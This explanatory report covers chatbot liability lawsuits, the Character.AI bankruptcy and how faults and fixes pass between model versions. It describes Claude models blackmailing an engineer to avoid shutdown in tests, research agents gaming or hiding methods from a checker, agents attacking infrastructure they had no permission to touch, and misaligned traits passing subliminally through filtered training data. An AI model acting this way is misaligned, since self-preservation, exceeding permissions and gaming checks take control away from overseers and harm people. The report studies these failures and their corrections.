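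The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT product liability cases. Coordination lets one judge manage similar lawsuits together, so the parties don't repeat the same arguments about documents and experts. The group contained at least 18 cases by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). In one week of October, eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

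A related case is going ahead in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a suit by the mother's estate in a California state court was not reason enough to dismiss the federal claim. He decided only that the two cases could proceed at the same time. The ruling, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, refers to the model as "GPT-o4", which is easy to confuse with o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. This error is harmless in a procedural ruling but could cause serious problems in an order to preserve a model's weights.

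### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with Google and Google's parent company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he believed he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company did not alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Her claim concerned the design of the app and its characters, so it did not depend on a particular model version.

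Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She let most of the claims proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway made no finding on whether the app had harmed anyone.

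A Google spokesperson told The Verge that Google and Character.AI were "completely separate" and that Google had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models (*Character ai lawsuit teen harmful messages mental health*, 2024). But Google had licensed the startup's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Conway also let claims against Google continue.

On 7 January 2026 Law360 reported on court filings in which Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc* lists the report). The settlements covered families in several states, including Florida, where Garcia had sued. They may give the families money sooner and spare them a trial, but they end the cases without a judgment on whether the app was defective. The app was still running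 in December 2026, with new restrictions for minors.

### Whether a later fix can be evidence

All these companies changed their products after the deaths, and their critics see the changes as admissions. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits that argument. It applies to *subsequent remedial measures*, which are steps taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use them to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the product or its design was defective, or that it needed a warning.

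The judge may admit the same evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes these points, proving who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible. Suppose the woman in the medication case had sued in a US federal court. She couldn't use the April version's correct answer to prove that the January version was defective. But if the developer's expert testified that no chatbot could reliably recognise dangerous drug combinations, her lawyer could show the jury that the April version did.

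The rule has two justifications. First, a repair is weak evidence of fault, since a careful company may improve a product after an accident that nobody could have prevented. Second, companies might delay repairs if each one helped the people suing them, which is also a justification for the EU's similar rule on later versions.

This second argument is weaker for a company with millions of users. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle's faulty gearbox, California's Supreme Court reasoned that a mass producer has good reason to fix a known defect whatever the rules of evidence, because leaving it alone risks many more injuries and lawsuits. The court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims about defective products.

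The Raines are suing over GPT-4o in a California court for both strict liability and negligence. Their lawyers may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that the model was defective, but the judge would tell the jury to ignore them when deciding whether OpenAI was negligent. In Soelberg's case, the federal rule would normally exclude the same evidence on both questions, so two juries could judge the same model on different evidence.

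It is also unclear how the rule applies to a new model version. Adding a guard to a machine is a single change with an obvious purpose, but a new version changes thousands of behaviours at once, and its developer may have planned the release before anyone was hurt. As worded, Rule 407 doesn't depend on the company's motive, so it probably covers a routine replacement that would have made the injury less likely. A developer may therefore get the rule's protection for an improvement it would have made anyway.

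Whether Rule 407 excludes evidence of a change depends more on when the developer made it than on why. If a pharmacy kept using the January version until June and a patient was injured in May, the patient could use the developer's April release to show that a safer version was already available, because that release came before the injury. The rule also doesn't exclude evidence that an older version behaved better, since an older version isn't a later measure. If Nelson's parents can prove that ChatGPT refused his questions before GPT-4o, Rule 407 won't prevent them from showing that refusal was possible.

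The rule also doesn't stop claimants from using reruns of the old weights as evidence, since testing the faulty version is not a repair. Claimants can usually obtain documents about a repair before trial, even if the jury never sees them. Most federal courts also admit reports that investigate what went wrong, because they treat only the resulting changes as remedial measures.

A developer has some legal protection when it corrects its model, but a frank explanation of the failure may become evidence against it, so its lawyers will probably prefer a release note about "improved health answers" to a detailed account that other developers could learn from. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Lawyers could argue over whether such a post is part of a repair or an admission that the existing safeguards were inadequate.

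The federal rule seems to give AI developers more protection than they need. They already have strong commercial reasons to replace their models every few months, and the rule sometimes excludes evidence from the only version an outsider can test. The rule would harm claimants much less if developers had to preserve the old weights and let experts run them, because claimants could then prove the defect without mentioning the newer model.

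### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

A defendant that outlasts its old models may still run out of money. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In Chapter 11, a company keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff.

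Character.AI proposed two deals. Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. A new company called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported on 2 December that neither deal was final and that a hearing was set for the following Monday. The next day, state attorneys general opposing the sales asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

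When a company enters bankruptcy, an *automatic stay* halts most lawsuits against it, and claimants have to submit their claims to the bankruptcy court instead. The stay does not normally protect other defendants, which is one reason it matters whom a plaintiff sues at the start. A lawsuit filed against Character.AI in August 2026 also names Google and Character.AI's two founders, according to *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026) by Gibbs Mura, the firm that brought the suit.

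Governments have more freedom than families to pursue a bankrupt company. The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) explains that a state can continue a case that enforces its safety laws and get an order to stop a harmful practice, but it can't use the case to collect money from the company. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI put engagement before children's safety, and Pennsylvania alleges that a chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Either state might therefore get changes to the app while the families wait for compensation.

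Most injured people are *unsecured creditors*, meaning they have no claim to any particular asset of the company. They share what remains after the company has paid its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $20 million remained for $80 million of accepted claims, each person would receive 25 cents per dollar owed, so a family owed $2 million would get $500,000. Insurance may add to this. Character Technologies had reached preliminary settlements with five families by the time of its first bankruptcy hearing, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. If it still owed them money under those agreements, they may have to wait with the other creditors for their share.

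### When a buyer inherits liability

What happens to old claims depends largely on the kind of deal.

| Deal | Claims for earlier harm | Harm after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchase of the company's shares, or a merger** | Stay with the company or pass to the merged one | The company that runs the model |
| **Purchase of assets outside bankruptcy** | Usually stay with the seller | The buyer, for what it runs |
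| **Purchase in bankruptcy "free and clear"** | Usually limited to the sale money and whatever else the seller has left | The buyer, for what it runs |
| **Licence** | Stay with the company that granted it | Each company, for its own products |
| **Closure without a sale** | Limited to remaining assets, insurance and other defendants | Nobody, unless someone else runs the model |

Outside bankruptcy, a buyer of assets inherits old liabilities in four main situations: it agreed to take them on, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is the old company under a new name, or the parties arranged the deal to escape creditors. California's Supreme Court added another in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A man fell from a ladder whose manufacturer had already sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept the factory, the brand and the customer list, and continued making the same ladders. The court held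 the buyer liable, partly because the sale had destroyed the man's chance of compensation from the original maker.

A company that bought a chatbot with its name, users and models, then released new versions of it, would look a lot like the ladder company. A *free and clear* order from a bankruptcy court is meant to protect such a buyer from liability for harms the seller caused. In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court read the power to grant these orders broadly, and protected TWA's buyer from employees' discrimination claims against TWA.

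The protection has limits. The National Law Review cites the General Motors bankruptcy, in which another appeals court distinguished inherited claims from claims about the buyer's own conduct after the sale. If Smirks and Pangs completes its purchase and keeps running a model that encourages self-harm, it can't rely on the sale order to excuse harm the model causes after the sale. It would also struggle to claim ignorance of the danger, since the lawsuits were public before it made an offer.

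The General Motors court also held that some drivers could still pursue claims over a faulty ignition switch, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not given them proper notice of the sale. The same reasoning could help chatbot users who don't yet realise they have been harmed. A developer's incident records would then be evidence of which users it should have warned.

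Disney's position is different because it is not taking over the app, its finished conversational models or its users' data. It wants the court to declare that it is not a continuation of Character Technologies and to bar claims based on the old business. That seems reasonable for a company that is only licensing tools. But Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the startup's 86 employees have moved to Disney. Disney may therefore have acquired much of the knowledge about the old failures without the liability for them.

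Disney and the former employees also negotiated releases from liability. The judge did not approve these when he allowed the sale process to go ahead, but he could consider them later. In the bankruptcy of the drug company Purdue Pharma, the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a reorganisation plan can't release anyone other than the bankrupt company from claims unless the claimants consent. It is less clear whether this applies to a sale. In a later case covered by Law Journal Newsletters (2025), a court observed that releases had long accompanied free and clear sales. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI dropped a paragraph from its proposed sale rules that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent. Under that paragraph, a family that had never heard of the sale could have been counted as agreeing to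 it.

There is a fair argument for protecting buyers from old claims. Character Technologies' banker approached 28 possible buyers or investors and found that the lawsuits put them off. If buyers had to take on every claim, there might be no sale, and the families would have less money to share. But the protection also lets a valuable product continue without its debts, so it is easiest to defend when the buyer pays a fair price, the money goes to the people with claims, and someone preserves the evidence.

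Preserving the evidence in this case could conflict with protecting children's privacy. The states have good reason to oppose selling conversations in which children discussed suicide, and Smirks and Pangs has agreed not to take the data of users under 18. But those conversations may also be the best evidence of what the chatbots told the children. If Character Technologies closes after the sale, the families could lose that evidence as well as the company they are suing, so the court will need to decide who keeps the records, who may see them and when to delete them.

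## How failures and corrections pass from one model to the next

A court judgment can make a developer pay for a failure, but it doesn't change any model's weights. A new model learns from a past failure only if someone changes the examples, rewards or text in its training, or the instructions it receives when it runs. In the medication case, the woman complained in June, after the April version came out, so nothing in that version could have been a response to her complaint. The developer might still have corrected the error for some other reason.

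### What a developer can change

The most direct correction is a new *example answer*. Someone at the company writes a question about taking blood thinners with anti-inflammatories, writes a correct answer, and adds both to the post-training data. The woman's conversation was deleted, but staff can write their own versions of her question. The model may learn only the cases in the examples, however. It might warn about ibuprofen and still approve naproxen, a similar painkiller.

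A *reward signal* has wider effects because it scores whatever the model writes. The developer could give low scores to any answer that approves a drug combination without mentioning the risk of bleeding. But a signal can have unintended effects, as when user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

*Filtering* removes bad material from the training data. This can stop a new model from learning an error, but it does not correct a model that has already learned it. The developer must also be able to recognise the bad material, which is difficult when the error is slight, as in a text that is slightly wrong about drug interactions.

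A *behaviour specification*, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a document that describes how a developer's models should act. Revising it has no effect on a model until staff use the new text to write examples, score answers or train the model on the document itself. A *standing instruction* in the system prompt takes effect immediately but does not change the model's weights.

| Change | What it can correct | How long it lasts |
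|---|---|---|
| **Example answers** | Particular mistakes, and related ones if the examples vary enough | As long as that version's weights; a successor may need the examples again |
| **Reward signal** | A general tendency | The same; removing a bad signal doesn't undo what the model has learned from it |
| **Filtered data** | A source of errors | For every model that learns from the filtered data; existing weights don't change |
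| **Behaviour specification** | The standard that staff train towards | Until someone revises it, but only in models whose training uses it |
| **Standing instruction** | Behaviour that the model can change when told to | While the instruction remains in a product's prompt |

A correction can disappear by accident. Suppose a developer corrects an error in one version during post-training, then builds the next version from the original pre-trained network. If nobody includes the corrective examples in the next version's post-training, the error may come back.

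### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a fault passed through several versions. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

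GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026, and this time the company found a pattern. Many of the goblins came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates per response was

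(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average. Dividing Nerdy's share of goblin mentions (66.7%) by its share of responses (2.5%) gives about 27, because that compares Nerdy with the average for all responses, including its own.

This ratio narrowed the search but didn't identify the cause. The prompt encouraged playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the model's training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures. Differences in topic can't explain this, since the tasks were the same. But the signal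 may have favoured playful writing, which happened to contain more goblins.

OpenAI had used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to answers without the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 to 4 in every 100 answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 2 to 4 in every 10,000 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can also change the other.

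Mentions of goblins could also spread to later models. Developers often use a model's outputs as example answers in further training. When a company reuses high-scoring outputs that mention goblins, the next round of training makes goblins more common. For example, if 1% of answers mentioned goblins and each round tripled the odds, the share would rise to about 3% after one round, 8% after two and 21% after three. When OpenAI searched the example answers for training GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

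OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, where OpenAI then added a standing instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the question.

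Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). The explanation included a command that let Codex users remove the instruction so that the model would mention goblins again, which makes sense only if the habit was still in the weights.

The figures all come from OpenAI, which did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins would disappear. Its explanation is well supported but not proven. OpenAI also published it too early to show whether the new rewards and filtered data had kept goblins out of the models after GPT-5.5.

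### What a harmless habit can show

The word "goblin" is convenient to study because a program can count its uses, and it is rare enough in ordinary conversation for a sudden rise to stand out. Nobody had been hurt, so OpenAI could publish the story without much legal risk. The case is good evidence that a reward for one setting can change behaviour in another, and that a fault can reach a successor model after the company has removed the original cause.

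This case can't show how often serious faults spread this way. A developer is more likely to screen its example answers for dangerous content than for whimsical metaphors, which could make harmful behaviour less likely to be passed on. But a false statement that two drugs are safe together has no distinctive word to search for and looks much like thousands of true statements about other drugs, so it would be harder to trace once it got through. Even with a searchable word, OpenAI took about four months to get from its first measurements to the cause.

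### Traits hidden in the training data

Filtering works only if someone can recognise the bad examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in experiments where this was apparently impossible. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers give one model, the *teacher*, an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a second model, the *student*, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

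*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that process images. Some preferences, such as a fondness for owls, are harmless, but the paper reports that the same effect can transmit misaligned behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the network from which both started. One proposed explanation is that words and numbers become linked by accident inside a network. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, so the teacher's lists contain more of them. A student with the same accidental links becomes more likely to say "owl" as it learns those numbers, while a student built on another network has different links. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

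Successive versions of a chatbot can easily meet this condition, since they may share a pre-trained network and the developer may train the new version on the old one's outputs. An unwanted tendency could then pass to the new version even if staff had removed every example in which they could see it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are sceptical that the effect is reliable enough to matter much. To save computing resources, LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, ordinary training adjusts 16 million weights, while the smallest add-on has 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Even with LoRA, it depended on the system prompt. One model learned from the number lists of a wolf-loving teacher. When given the same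 system prompt as in training, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% measured before training.

Feng and colleagues also found almost no transfer when they trained all of a student model's weights on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student chose the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest add-on. But training all the weights did transfer the preference when they used far more data, which large developers have. To their surprise, methods for keeping a model close to its original weights made the effect stronger. Developers therefore can't assume that a small, cautious update will prevent hidden traits from passing to the new model.

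The effect may still be too crude to pass on a medical error. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". A false belief about two kinds of drug seems closer in complexity to that idea than to a love of cats.

Ordinary text may be more likely than lists of numbers to pass a preference from one model to another. In a variant called *phantom transfer*, the teacher has a preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, and answers everyday requests. Researchers use fixed rules and an AI judge to remove any answer that refers to the preference, but a student trained on the remaining answers acquires it anyway, sometimes even when its base model differs from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference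 in the filtered text, which people and AI judges could often identify. A developer that filters its data once and finds nothing suspicious may therefore have missed traces that a closer reading would reveal.

### Reports of misbehaviour as training text

Incident databases, court filings and news stories about AI failures end up on the internet, where developers collect text for pre-training. A model might learn from these accounts that AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly itself. Accountability depends on people being able to read about failures, but publishing these accounts could then contribute to new failures.

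In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by comparing four versions of a fairly small model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, such as news articles and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the training text. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

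Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without them |
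|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad behaviour added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good behaviour added** | 9% | 6% |

Adding accounts of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only on questions about similar situations. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the accounts of misbehaviour had done. Adding examples of good behaviour produced a far larger improvement than the filter did.

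Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same post-training, which included safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

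Choosing between two written options is a limited test of what a model would do, and a much larger commercial model might respond differently. Still, these results give developers little reason to want fewer public reports of failures. A company that worries about the effect can leave such reports out of its training data, or add examples of good behaviour, and the reports can stay public.

### How Anthropic reduced blackmail in tests

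Anthropic has published a detailed account of a serious fault and its correction in later models. In an experiment with a fictional company, an AI model that handles email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that the problem surfaced in Claude 4, the first model family the company assessed for such behaviour during training.

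*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes: Anthropic's safety training accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training encouraged it, or the safety training failed to cover such situations. It concludes that the third was mainly responsible. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, and none showed the model using tools such as email. The paper suggests that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI in a dramatic story would behave. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

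Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of bad behaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

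A much smaller dataset achieved the same improvement with examples that looked quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the dataset's last production stage, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this stage, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

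They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on them and the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through further training with reward signals. However, that training also aimed to make the model less harmful, so it was a fairly easy test of whether the correction would last. Months of training on programming tasks might gradually undo it.

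According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on close copies of a failure may therefore improve the test score without correcting much else.

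Anthropic also stated that internet text portraying AI as evil was the original cause of the blackmail. This goes further than the evidence from Kutasov and colleagues. Good stories reduced the blackmail rate, but so did examples of ethical advice, and a remedy's success doesn't necessarily show what caused the problem. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would have to pre-train another model without such text and see whether it still blackmails.

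Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could cause harm, and that they ran most experiments on small and medium-sized models. They don't fully understand why some methods worked, and don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recognizes the progress on blackmail but reports that newer models from several companies misbehaved in other simulated situations.

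### Automating the search for corrections

It takes people a long time to find a method for correcting a failure, train a model with it and check the result. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an AI agent to do some of this work, and Anthropic researchers and a colleague from UC Berkeley later tried the approach on a wider range of problems. Their blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title of the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes their results more accurately.

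The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and unsupported claims. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed corrections and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed:

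closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. This discouraged them from doing well on one test and neglecting the rest. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two fractions. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one test and 2% on the other would have a geometric mean of only 10%, compared with an ordinary average of 26%.

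For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never worked on. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

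For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may have been luck.

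Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a test or tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that checked their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One experiment closely resembled the situation of a developer preparing its next version. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early, partly trained copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model's safety score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The agent's result is remarkable for so few examples, but it had worked specifically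 on raising that score, while the released model's training had to deal with many problems that the score doesn't measure.

Chen and colleagues didn't check whether any of the corrections survive long training on other tasks, which a new version usually goes through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern: automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then release a faulty model with more confidence than before. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about research that is hard to check, whereas Chen and colleagues chose failures for which good tests already existed.

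Rare and newly discovered failures usually have no such tests. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Until such a tool exists, agents of this kind could work on the blood thinner error only after someone at the company had read the woman's complaint and written the test questions.

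## How a new version is tested for old failures

After the complaint in June, the developer of the medication chatbot will probably release another version within months. Before it does, someone should check whether the new version still tells people on blood thinners that anti-inflammatories are safe. Software engineers call this a *regression test*. They run it on every new version to make sure that an old fault hasn't come back and that there are no *regressions*, which are failures on things the old version got right.

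### From a complaint to a permanent test

Staff first remove personal data from the complaint, including the woman's name, her hospital and the dates. They keep the drugs, the dose and any illness that affects the correct answer. If an unusual combination of illnesses could identify her, they can change details that don't affect that answer.

Next they write variants, because a model could memorize a single question. One variant might replace ibuprofen with naproxen, and another might mention the blood thinner ten messages before the painkiller question. Some variants need a different correct answer. Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller for people on blood thinners, so a model that warns against every painkiller should fail a variant that asks about paracetamol.

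Staff also have to define a pass. An answer might pass if it explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users have reported for factual errors, and records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Both measures are useful because a model could give the right warning about blood thinners and then invent a dose.

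The developer should set the release threshold before anyone sees the results, or people will be tempted to excuse a bad score. It might run 20 variants of a question 50 times each and block the release if more than two of the 1,000 answers are dangerous. It could also set a limit for each variant. Two dangerous answers to the same variant would pass the overall limit, but people who phrased their question that way would get dangerous advice about 4% of the time.

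Finally, the test has to stay out of the training data. The developer can train on some variants and reserve the rest for testing, restrict who can see the reserved ones, and search new training data for copies of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests of the model GPT-6 Astra against *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. Half the prompts in a fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

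OpenAI also built a test in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI took very difficult hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden text called a flag, and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI reports that it did not build training exercises to match this test, though its training did penalise cheating in other tasks.

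Developers sometimes drop a test once new models almost always pass it, as OpenAI did with two tests for malicious hidden instructions. Such a test no longer helps compare good models, but it could still reveal the return of an old fault, and it costs little to keep running.

### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the developer runs the same 10,000 prompts on both versions. The old version fails 500 and the new one fails 400, so the failure rate drops from 5% to 4%. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt may still show that the new version fails some prompts the old one passed.

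| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 9,250 | 250 | 9,500 |
| **Old version failed** | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version fixed 350 of the old version's 500 failures but introduced 250 new ones. Most of its 400 failures are therefore on prompts that the old version answered correctly.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called such cases *negative flips*. They studied image classifiers, and gave the example of photo software that starts to mislabel pictures it used to get right. Their *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, which here is 250 / 10,000 = 2.5%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of cases the old version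 got right, which here is 250 / 9,500, or about 2.6%. The two rates can differ much more when the old version was often wrong, so a developer that publishes one should say which it used.

Negative flips can occur even when overall accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image network, trained from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences were split evenly between images only the first copy got right and images only the second got right, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy.

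Language models have the same problem. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human judgements of how relevant a passage was to a search query with those of successive versions of several models. Llama 3.1 agreed with people far more often than Llama 3 did, but had a regression rate of 6.7%.

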